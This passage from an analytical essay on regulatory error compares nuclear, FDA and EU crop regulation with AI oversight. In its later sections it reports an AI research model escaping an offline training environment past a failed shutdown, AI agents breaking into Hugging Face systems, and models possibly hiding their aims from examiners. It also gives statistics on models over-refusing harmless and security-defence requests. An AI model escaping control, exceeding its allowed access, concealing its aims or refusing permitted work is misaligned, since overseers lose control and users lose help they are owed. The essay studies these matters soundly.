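| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 2026 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Late June or 1 July 2026 (accounts differ) |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July 2026 |
| Groves | Oklo | Announced by 6 August 2026 |

Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and Oklo finished Groves in less than a year. The NRC's staff had needed 18 months just to evaluate the safety of Hermes, though Hermes is a much more demanding project, designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat. Aalo-X started at zero power, and so did Mark-0, as World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026) reports. At zero power a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat and very little radioactive waste.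 Such a test can't hurt many people, which is a good reason to allow it quickly. But it doesn't show whether the reactor would stay cool in an accident at full power, the question at the AEC's long hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s.

The department achieved some of this speed by relaxing its own requirements in private. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, found that officials had overhauled a set of safety directives and shared the new versions with the companies that had to follow them, but not with the public. These greatly reduced the requirements for security and environmental protection. The department published them about a month after Brumfiel's story. Days after the story appeared, the department also excluded the test reactors from the environmental law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling (Michigan Public, 2026).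 The developers therefore didn't have to disclose how their reactors might harm the environment, and officials didn't have to publish the usual assessment of what an accident could do.

Outsiders had no chance to point out a mistake in the new directives before companies began to design reactors around them. A public process would have given them that chance, though it would have taken longer, and most objections might have failed, as they did in the hearings Linda Cohen studied. Brumfiel (2026), in *The White House has quietly rewritten nuclear regulations*, quotes an official, Seth Cohen, telling the companies about the pace the department expected: "our job is to meet you." That attitude is reasonable for a sponsor, but it is worrying here because the department is also the only body that can tell a company to stop.

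The extent of the department's authority is also uncertain. The law that created the NRC requires an NRC licence for most demonstration reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump's order treated the pilot reactors as research under the department's control, which falls outside that requirement. The companies' plans blur this distinction. Deep Fission, which wants to place reactors in boreholes a mile deep, says its test reactor will later become a commercial plant with an NRC licence.

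### What the NRC has changed

A company that wants to sell power still has to apply to the NRC. The rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 determines how much of the Energy Department's work it will accept. Trump's order said that when the Energy or War Department had tested a design, the NRC should look only at new risks and not revisit those the department had already addressed.

The final rule gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more discretion than that. Under *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, an applicant may cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that a design is safe, but must explain how that evidence satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in the design, the site or the hazards.

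The effect on safety depends on how closely the NRC's staff check the department's findings. Suppose each agency's review catches nine out of ten serious flaws. If the two reviews are independent, both will miss only one flaw in a hundred. If the NRC accepts the department's findings without checking them, one in ten will get through. Real reviews are never fully independent, since engineers at both agencies learn from the same textbooks, so a second review probably adds less than this. But the less the staff check, the more time they save and the more of the second review's benefit they lose.

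The NRC completed this rule quickly by the standards of American rulemaking. It took less than seven months from proposal to final rule, with 136 comment submissions to consider. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) dates the proposal to 2 April and calls the result the first major change to reactor regulations made final under the order. An agency that wants to change a rule can evidently still do so, provided that the rule is narrow and the White House supports it.

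Larger changes have taken longer. Trump wanted proposals by February 2026 and final rules by November, but the NRC did not produce the two most important proposals until July. Nieh told Murphy in September that final rules would keep appearing well into 2027.

| Change | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Evidence from Energy and War Department reactors | Final rule, October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final rule, October 2026 |
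| Narrower reviews by the advisory committee | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |
| Separate licensing rules for microreactors | Proposed May 2026 |
| Removal of ALARA | Proposed July 2026 |
| Rewrite of the main reactor licensing rules | Proposed July 2026 |

The rule on contested hearings seems likely to save time with little loss of safety. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, while the review continues. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports a target of about a year for most cases. The standards an applicant must meet stay the same, but opponents may have to argue about a safety analysis that the staff have not yet completed.

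The advisory committee will concentrate on important safety issues and what the NRC calls "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change probably matters less than its supporters or critics might think. The committee's reports accounted for only about 3% of the time spent on the combined licences, so there was little delay to remove. Its most useful recent finding, about NuScale's diluted coolant, concerned a new kind of design, which it would still review. The NRC's use of a direct final rule is odder, because agencies are supposed to keep such rules for routine matters that nobody will oppose, and shrinking the role of an independent safety panel hardly fits that description.

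The rewrite of the licensing rules is far bigger. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) puts the proposal at 553 pages. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements and rely more on estimates of risk, for existing plants as well as new ones. The AEC's programme against ratcheting lacked this kind of review in 1973. The success of the NRC's review will depend on whether officials can tell which requirements are no longer useful, and they are trying to do this for all of them at once, against a deadline.

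### Dropping ALARA

The NRC's radiation proposal would keep the existing dose limits but remove the duty to keep doses as far below them as is reasonably achievable, known as ALARA. Plants would instead have to take a fixed series of precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. Nieh says that this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, as saying that ALARA had given companies a "moving target".

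Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that the NRC would loosen one standard. Plants currently have to be designed so that their emissions would give a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site a dose of no more than 10 millirem a year. The NRC would raise this to 25. By the NRC's risk estimate, an extra 15 millirem a year for 70 years would increase that person's chance of dying of cancer by about 0.06 percentage points. Hardly anyone lives at the boundary of a nuclear plant, so the total harm to the public would be small even if emissions rose to the new standard.

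The effect on workers could be larger. The legal limit for a radiation worker is 5 rem a year, and the average dose has stayed well below it. On the same estimate, a worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 30 years would have a risk of fatal cancer nearly 9 percentage points higher. At 2 rem a year, the limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for a worker's average dose, the increase would be about 3.5 points. The NRC once considered adopting the lower limit but decided it wasn't worth the cost, because workers' actual doses were already lower than that. ALARA had helped keep those doses low. Kathryn Higley, the president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, thinks the United States may need to align with other countries' limits if ALARA is dropped.

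The NRC expects doses to stay low anyway, since areas with more radiation require restricted access and extra surveys, which cost money. This is plausible for large plants with established routines, but nobody has tested it on start-ups building their first reactor. Lyman would improve ALARA instead of dropping it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy who thinks more clarity would help, had also expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the principle. Since critics of ALARA mostly complain that inspectors ignore the cost of reducing a dose, a fixed price per person-rem would have addressed the complaint more directly.

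### Correction or sacrifice

Reformers think the NRC deserved this treatment because it spent decades adding requirements and taking years over decisions, and its officials never had to count what the country lost as a result. People in both parties held this opinion, as the ADVANCE Act shows. Reformers can also point to the test reactors, which started within months once a different agency was in charge.

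In *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025), a statement published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman, by contrast, called Hanson's dismissal part of an effort to undermine the agency's "independence and integrity". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the government was lowering nuclear safety standards to power data centres and justifying this by citing a supposed AI race with other countries.

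These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different measures. The hearing rule and the limit on late design changes address delays that researchers had documented long before the current demand for data centres. Dismissing a commissioner who had presided over faster approvals doesn't correct any delay. Neither does rewriting safety directives in secret, since the department could have published them the day it sent them to the companies. A reformer can support the first two measures and oppose the other two, as some of the nuclear advocates in Martucci's report appear to do.

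Neither side can yet point to safety results, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that a regulator could double their frequency without anyone noticing for decades. The first visible outcome will be how many reactors companies build, and the experience of the 2010s suggests that a quick licence will not be enough to get them built.

### Why the attack came so late

Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, 47 years before Trump signed the order. If obstruction leads to attacks on a regulator, it did so slowly in this case.

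In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who oversaw the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) funding, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it changed how it treated existing plants. The NRC introduced a new inspection system that concentrated on the largest risks, and Congress never made a cut of that size. The threat was tied to a specific complaint and faded once the agency responded. However, the complaint concerned plants that utilities already owned, and hardly anyone was pushing for the right to build new ones.

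For most of the following two decades, nobody had much reason to challenge the nuclear regulator, because its slowness did little harm to companies that no longer wanted a licence. American electricity use barely grew between about 2007 and 2020, and utilities that needed a new plant could build one that burned gas. Demand then began to rise, partly because of data centres. In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart, and Google and Amazon signed agreements with reactor developers.

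The applicants had changed too, as investors had put billions of dollars into companies that design small reactors. A utility can respond to a slow review by building a gas plant, but a start-up whose only product is a reactor will run out of money, so the start-up has far more reason to demand a faster regulator or a way round the existing one. Public support for nuclear energy had also grown, from 44% of Americans in 2016 to 61% in 2025, according to Gallup.

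This suggests that a regulator endangers itself through obstruction when politically influential people badly want what it is holding back. Reformers drew their arguments, and much of the content of the reforms, from the NRC's record of delay. Rising demand and a president determined to control independent agencies seem to explain the timing. Speeding up may therefore not protect a regulator, since the NRC was approving test reactors faster than it had in decades when the order came.

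### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the NRC to replace the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was criticized mainly for being too lax, not too cautious. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. By the early 1970s many people thought the AEC was putting promotion ahead of regulation. At the hearings on emergency cooling, scientists from government laboratories testified to doubts that the AEC had played down. In October 1974 Congress divided the AEC's work between the NRC, which would only regulate, and a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

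Slowness also played a part in the AEC's abolition. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and, presumably, do it faster. When the AEC was abolished, it had a reputation for being too close to the industry, yet its reviews were taking two years or more. This suggests that a regulator can be both captured and obstructive. It also shows that a safety regulator can be abolished for appearing too lax.

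When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), its regulatory staff moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and took their rules, guides and pending applications with them, and reviews kept getting longer. A legislature that closes a regulator for being slow should not expect a faster one if the successor inherits the same staff, procedures and unanswered questions about risk.

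The split removed one conflict of interest, but the pilot programme has partly restored it. The Energy Department descends from the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear power, and it now authorises the reactors whose success it promotes. When Aalo's reactor started, the department called it "yet another win for the American nuclear energy renaissance" in a press release. Having to announce a success by 4 July also makes it harder for officials to decide that a reactor isn't ready.

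### Going around the FDA

Patients have repeatedly gone around the FDA to get both good and bad drugs. In the 1980s, people with AIDS formed buyers' clubs to import unapproved medicines, and in 1988 the FDA decided to tolerate small imports for personal use, as critics of obstruction would predict. In the 1970s, cancer patients had gone to similar lengths to get laetrile, a substance made from apricot stones, and more than twenty states legalised it in defiance of the FDA. In a trial of 178 patients published in 1982, laetrile did nothing for their cancer, and some of them had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood. The FDA had been right to refuse approval, but patients went around it because they were desperate.

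The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 followed similar laws in about forty states. It applies to patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They don't need permission from the FDA or an ethics board to ask a company for any drug that has passed the first stage of human testing, though the company can refuse.

Very few patients have used Right to Try. The FDA's annual summaries list only a handful of drugs a year that companies have supplied under it. By contrast, the agency receives well over a thousand requests a year under expanded access, its own programme for seriously ill patients, and allows more than 99% of them. Companies have little reason to prefer Right to Try, because they need the FDA's approval to sell the drug later and would lose the agency's advice on doses and side effects.

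The Act is therefore a poor example of lawmakers going around a regulator because it was obstructive. The FDA was already allowing nearly every request when Congress passed the law. Supporters of the law may have been reacting to the agency's reputation, which changes more slowly than its decisions, or to refusals by drug companies, which the law did nothing to prevent. The FDA kept its power over what companies can sell.

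In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA, though it said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers. The FDA had reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator in the world for years, but that did not protect it from an administration that wanted a smaller government.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops are the best evidence that a strict system can survive. A company that wants to sell GM seed to farmers in the European Union needs approval for each crop. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, but the European Commission and member states' governments decide.

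The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The EU resumed approving imports, but it approved almost nothing for farmers to grow. An application to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507 dates from 2001. The European Food Safety Authority repeatedly found it about as safe as ordinary maize, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The following year, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval. Farmers still can't plant it. The only GM crop they can grow is another maize, approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain.

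The EU's regulation of GM crops comes closer to blanket obstruction than anything the NRC has done, and politicians responded by making the crops easier to refuse. Since 2015, each member state has been able to ban them on its territory without showing that they are dangerous, and more than half quickly did so.

Public opinion is the obvious reason. A European survey in 2010 found three opponents of GM food for every supporter, and no country in which supporters were a majority. European shoppers also had plenty of ordinary food, so they lost nothing they could see. The seed companies had far more at stake, but they could sell elsewhere. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to the United States in 2012. Livestock farmers might have been powerful opponents of the rules, but they could still buy imported GM soya for feed. Europe authorises these imports, so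 buying them isn't circumvention, but it probably relieved the pressure in a similar way.

American reactor start-ups had no such outlet in 2025. They had investors to satisfy and customers who needed electricity, and a president was willing to act for them. The contrast suggests that a regulator's survival depends little on how many things it refuses, and more on who wants those things and whether they can get them, or something similar, elsewhere.

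In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the EU's GM requirements. They did this through ordinary legislation, 27 years after approvals first stopped, and kept the rules for older kinds of GM crop.

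## Which way existing AI oversight errs

No American agency licenses frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, but developers face some checks. State laws require them to disclose how they manage risk, their own staff decide when to stop a training run or hold back a model, and automated filters control whether a model answers a request. The laws and the companies' own decisions have stopped very little so far, and most of their known mistakes involve allowing too much, whereas the filters block harmless requests every day.

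### State laws on frontier AI

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a less strict law, SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "very light-touch". SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

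Before New York's RAISE Act took effect, it also lost the provision that could have stopped a release. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, the privacy association IAPP reports. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text without the ban and with much lower fines. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text also lacks the outside audits that earlier drafts required.

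Illinois brought the audits back in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

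None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. The Illinois law comes closest. From January 2027, it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But this is closer to registering a business than to licensing a reactor, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

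These laws give officials no power to refuse a model, so officials can't wrongly refuse one. The laws can still fail in their purpose of disclosure if what companies disclose is of little use. The Illinois audits will check whether companies follow "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that promises little can pass easily, while one that breaks an ambitious promise risks a fine.

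The requirements have grown from one state to the next. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. This could be the start of a pattern in which requirements only tighten, though there are signs against it. New York rewrote its Act to match California's more closely, and Illinois will let a developer satisfy parts of its law by complying with an equivalent federal regime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". In practice, developers will follow one set of rules with a few local additions.

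The laws may be harder to update than to comply with. The Illinois law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law won't cover them until the legislature changes the number. The state's emergency management agency will recommend updates every year, but only from 2029. New York is better prepared because the RAISE Act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But American rulemaking has a record of being slow, so the office may not be able to use that power quickly.

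### The attempts to override state law

The campaign against these laws started before any of them existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, before SB 53 took effect and before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them.

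These attacks can't have been a response to obstruction, because no state had blocked a model or had the power to. Opponents mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Nuclear licensing shows that this prediction about accumulating rules wasn't absurd, but the three frontier laws have so far converged.

Federal bills that would regulate frontier AI would also override the state laws. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, would displace all three. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would also displace them.

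Anthropic's draft would make a model much harder to stop. The government could block one only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

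Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require an imminent risk, so they differ mainly in whom the government has to convince and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary makes the finding, defends it in a hearing and has to renew it. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to win in court before they could stop anything, and the judge would decide "without deference" to them or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. A court with no particular knowledge of AI would have to settle a technical dispute while the risk was imminent.

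The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from not blocking the model. His objection is partly unfair, because the court would have to find a risk of catastrophe before it got to that stage. But the one-sided instruction does tilt the decision in the opposite direction from drug approval, where officials tend to overlook lost benefits.

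The draft would also be hard to revise. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Congress took twenty years to fix section 112 of the Clean Air Act, and AI is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

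The export restrictions on two of its models had given Anthropic a reason to want protection from officials, and a company in that position might well prefer a judge to a cabinet secretary. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

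### The European Union's postponement

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws, because companies may not sell high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess people for loans, until they can show that the systems meet its requirements. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

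The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets out general requirements, such as managing risks and keeping people in charge, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into specifications companies could follow. The law firm Cooley says key standards were still missing, which left companies unsure how to show they complied. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason and adds that work on the standards continues.

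If the original date had stood, the EU might have created wrongful refusals by accident, because cautious companies that couldn't tell what the law required would have kept harmless products off the market. The driving authority's gear-change rule kept safe drivers off the road in a similar way. By postponing the duties for 16 months, the EU chose the opposite error, since companies can sell an unfair hiring system during that time without meeting the new requirements. Some of that effect will outlast the delay, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly.

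The episode shows both slowness and an ability to recover from it. The standards took too long, but the EU adopted the final text of the delay on 29 June 2026, just over seven months after the European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Lawmakers also removed some duties on machinery that overlapped with other laws, but they tightened the Act elsewhere by banning apps that produce fake nude images of people.

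The Commission also wanted to make compliance cheaper, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for the postponement. The postponement is weak evidence about how the Act handles catastrophic risk, because the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw such a model, but this power is too new to judge.

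### How developers check themselves

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. The model was meant to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

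According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

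The eleven-day pause looks more like OpenAI correcting an earlier wrongful approval than like over-caution, even though the model had only asked a chatbot for help. The pause had a stated cause and a condition for ending it, and it did end. OpenAI had let the run start based on an assumption in the safety case that the incident proved false. The incident also exposed a shutdown that didn't work, and either fault could have mattered far more with a different model.

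State laws might not have required OpenAI to report the escape. In Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escape that harmed nobody could fall outside both definitions. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have to report near misses of this kind to the NRC, and Benson could study reactor safety only because they do.

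This was OpenAI's second slowdown in two months. In August it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For now, the new requirements are a response to failures that had just happened. If a cheaper method works as well in a few years and OpenAI still runs the old one alongside it, that will be a small example of a safety procedure outlasting the need for it.

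Outsiders could not have ordered either pause, and they struggle even to learn how well a company's safeguards work. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from AI doing research and development was very low.

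METR's next review covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

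If the risk was low, Anthropic was not wrong to approve its models by using them. But the argument for low risk rests on the models' limited ability. A driving examiner can safely pass a weak candidate whose car can't go above walking pace, but will need a better reason when the candidate buys a faster car. Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so the argument may not hold for long.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning should come before the danger. But a threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

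For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more evidence than it had for the previous review, but the public did not. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, and METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

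In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, Anthropic also dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Calvin counts this among Anthropic's failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His defense has some merit, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the change is the reverse of a ratchet, because the company gave up its strictest commitment just as its models were approaching the point where it might have applied.

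An outsider should not expect over-caution from a developer judging its own models. A delay directly costs the developer sales and lets competitors gain on it, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The FDA is in nearly the opposite position. Companies do sometimes hold back. In defending Anthropic's record, Amodei cites a delay to its Mythos model, as well as biology safeguards that cost the company business.

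Developers that try to slow down together also face antitrust risk. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call to slow AI development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means that a model or filter declines a harmless request. It is the same kind of error as the FDA rejecting a good drug, on a very small scale. Researchers can measure over-refusal far more precisely than wrongful drug rejections because companies can test a model on thousands of requests in a day.

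One of the largest tests is OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues presented in 2025. They used language models to write 80,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, sorted into ten subjects such as violence and privacy. They added 600 harmful requests for comparison and tested 32 models. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that both kinds of refusal ranked the models in the same order.

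That is the same trade-off as in the driving test. The result doesn't show how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers wrote their requests to provoke refusals. They also used other language models to classify which requests were harmless, and those models may have misclassified some.

In January 2025, Anthropic published a paper by Sharma and colleagues on filters that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. Of 10,000 artificial attacks, 86% got a harmful answer from the model without the filters and 4.4% did with them. In a sample of ordinary conversations with real users, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also required about 24% more computation. An earlier version had also resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

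A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the computing cost, while remaining hard to defeat. Better filters had thus reduced wrongful refusals by nearly seven eighths without an obvious loss of protection. Regulators of drugs and reactors have rarely improved a test that much in a year. (Anthropic was measuring its own product and had an interest in good results, though it also had every reason to stop annoying its customers.)

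Even with the better filter, most of the refused requests will be harmless. The filter would refuse about 500 requests in a million conversations. If one of the million were a real attempt to make a biological weapon, there would be hundreds of wrongful refusals for each correct one. That could easily be worth it, since most of the people wrongly refused would lose a few minutes and the weapon could kill thousands.

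An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose one conversation in 500 concerns laboratory biology, and all the refusals fall on those conversations. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all traffic would then refuse a quarter of the conversations about laboratory biology. Someone studying vaccines might find the model close to useless, though most users would never notice the filter.

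Computer security shows the problem most clearly because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American student teams protect computer networks against professional attackers. Models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. Models also refused more often when students explained that they had permission to do the work.

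These refusals are harder to excuse than the biology ones. A defender who can't get help leaves a network open to attack, so the filter can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent. Models in the study seem to have responded to alarming words rather than to the student's intent, and a stricter or looser threshold wouldn't fix that.

OpenAI changed its training in 2025 partly for this reason. It had trained earlier models to answer or refuse based largely on how dangerous the request seemed. For GPT-5, it rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety rules, so the model could explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI reported that this made answers safer and more helpful when a request could have had a good or bad purpose.

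Anthropic and OpenAI also let some vetted researchers use their models with fewer restrictions. This is licensing by a private company, and it has familiar drawbacks. A biologist at a large university can probably prove who they are and what they are working on, but a student or an independent researcher may not be able to, and may turn to a competitor whose model has fewer restrictions.

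## Would an AI guardian decay into blanket obstruction?

None of today's AI laws creates a body that could refuse models for years. Some people want such a body, and others warn that it would go the way of the worst licensing agencies. The full version of the warning has six premises:

1. People blame the guardian more for what it permits than for what it refuses.
2. Its requirements accumulate.
3. Its procedures keep it from correcting its mistakes.
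4. The cost of its refusals grows, and falls on people and companies able to respond.
5. They can bypass or abolish it.
6. The world is then less safe than it would have been under a more permissive guardian.

The conclusion depends on all six steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only about a 26% chance, so someone could find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

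### Fears of a permanent halt

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would adopt restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as in Germany in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after Fukushima became a plan to close every plant. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, which Barnett thinks is roughly what happened to American nuclear power.

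Barnett's main reason was that AI developers might face a test nobody could pass. An advanced model might hide its aims even from people examining it closely, so Barnett doubted that developers could prove a model safe within decades. If the law required that proof, officials would have to refuse every model, even those they wanted to approve. Barnett was still sympathetic to requiring licences to deploy powerful systems.

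The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, raised a similar worry in a 2023 interview with UnHerd. He feared that AI could become so stigmatised that nobody would dare say anything good about it, and that society might "overshoot" into a "permafrost" in which it never developed advanced AI. He called this outcome unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and said people should still worry about AI somewhat more than they did, but some commentators thought he had changed sides. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent halt between 1% and 10%, assuming that the technology isn't too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades.

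Barnett and Bostrom feared that a guardian would last too long, whereas the six premises imply that it wouldn't last. The same guardian can't block AI forever and also lose its power for doing so. Blame, accumulating rules and rigid procedure could lead to either outcome. Which one happens depends on how much people lose from the refusals and who can do something about them.

### Blame and accumulating requirements

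*AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty essay against licensing AI companies, applies a familiar criticism of drug regulators to AI, arguing that the public would blame officials for harmful products they had licensed but not for good companies they had turned away.

Events in 2026 suggest that an official who licensed an AI model would be blamed if it later caused harm. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand mandatory government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups wrote that the incidents "demand a strong response" in the letter, which ARI (2026) published. No official had licensed the models involved, but one who had would presumably have been the first target.

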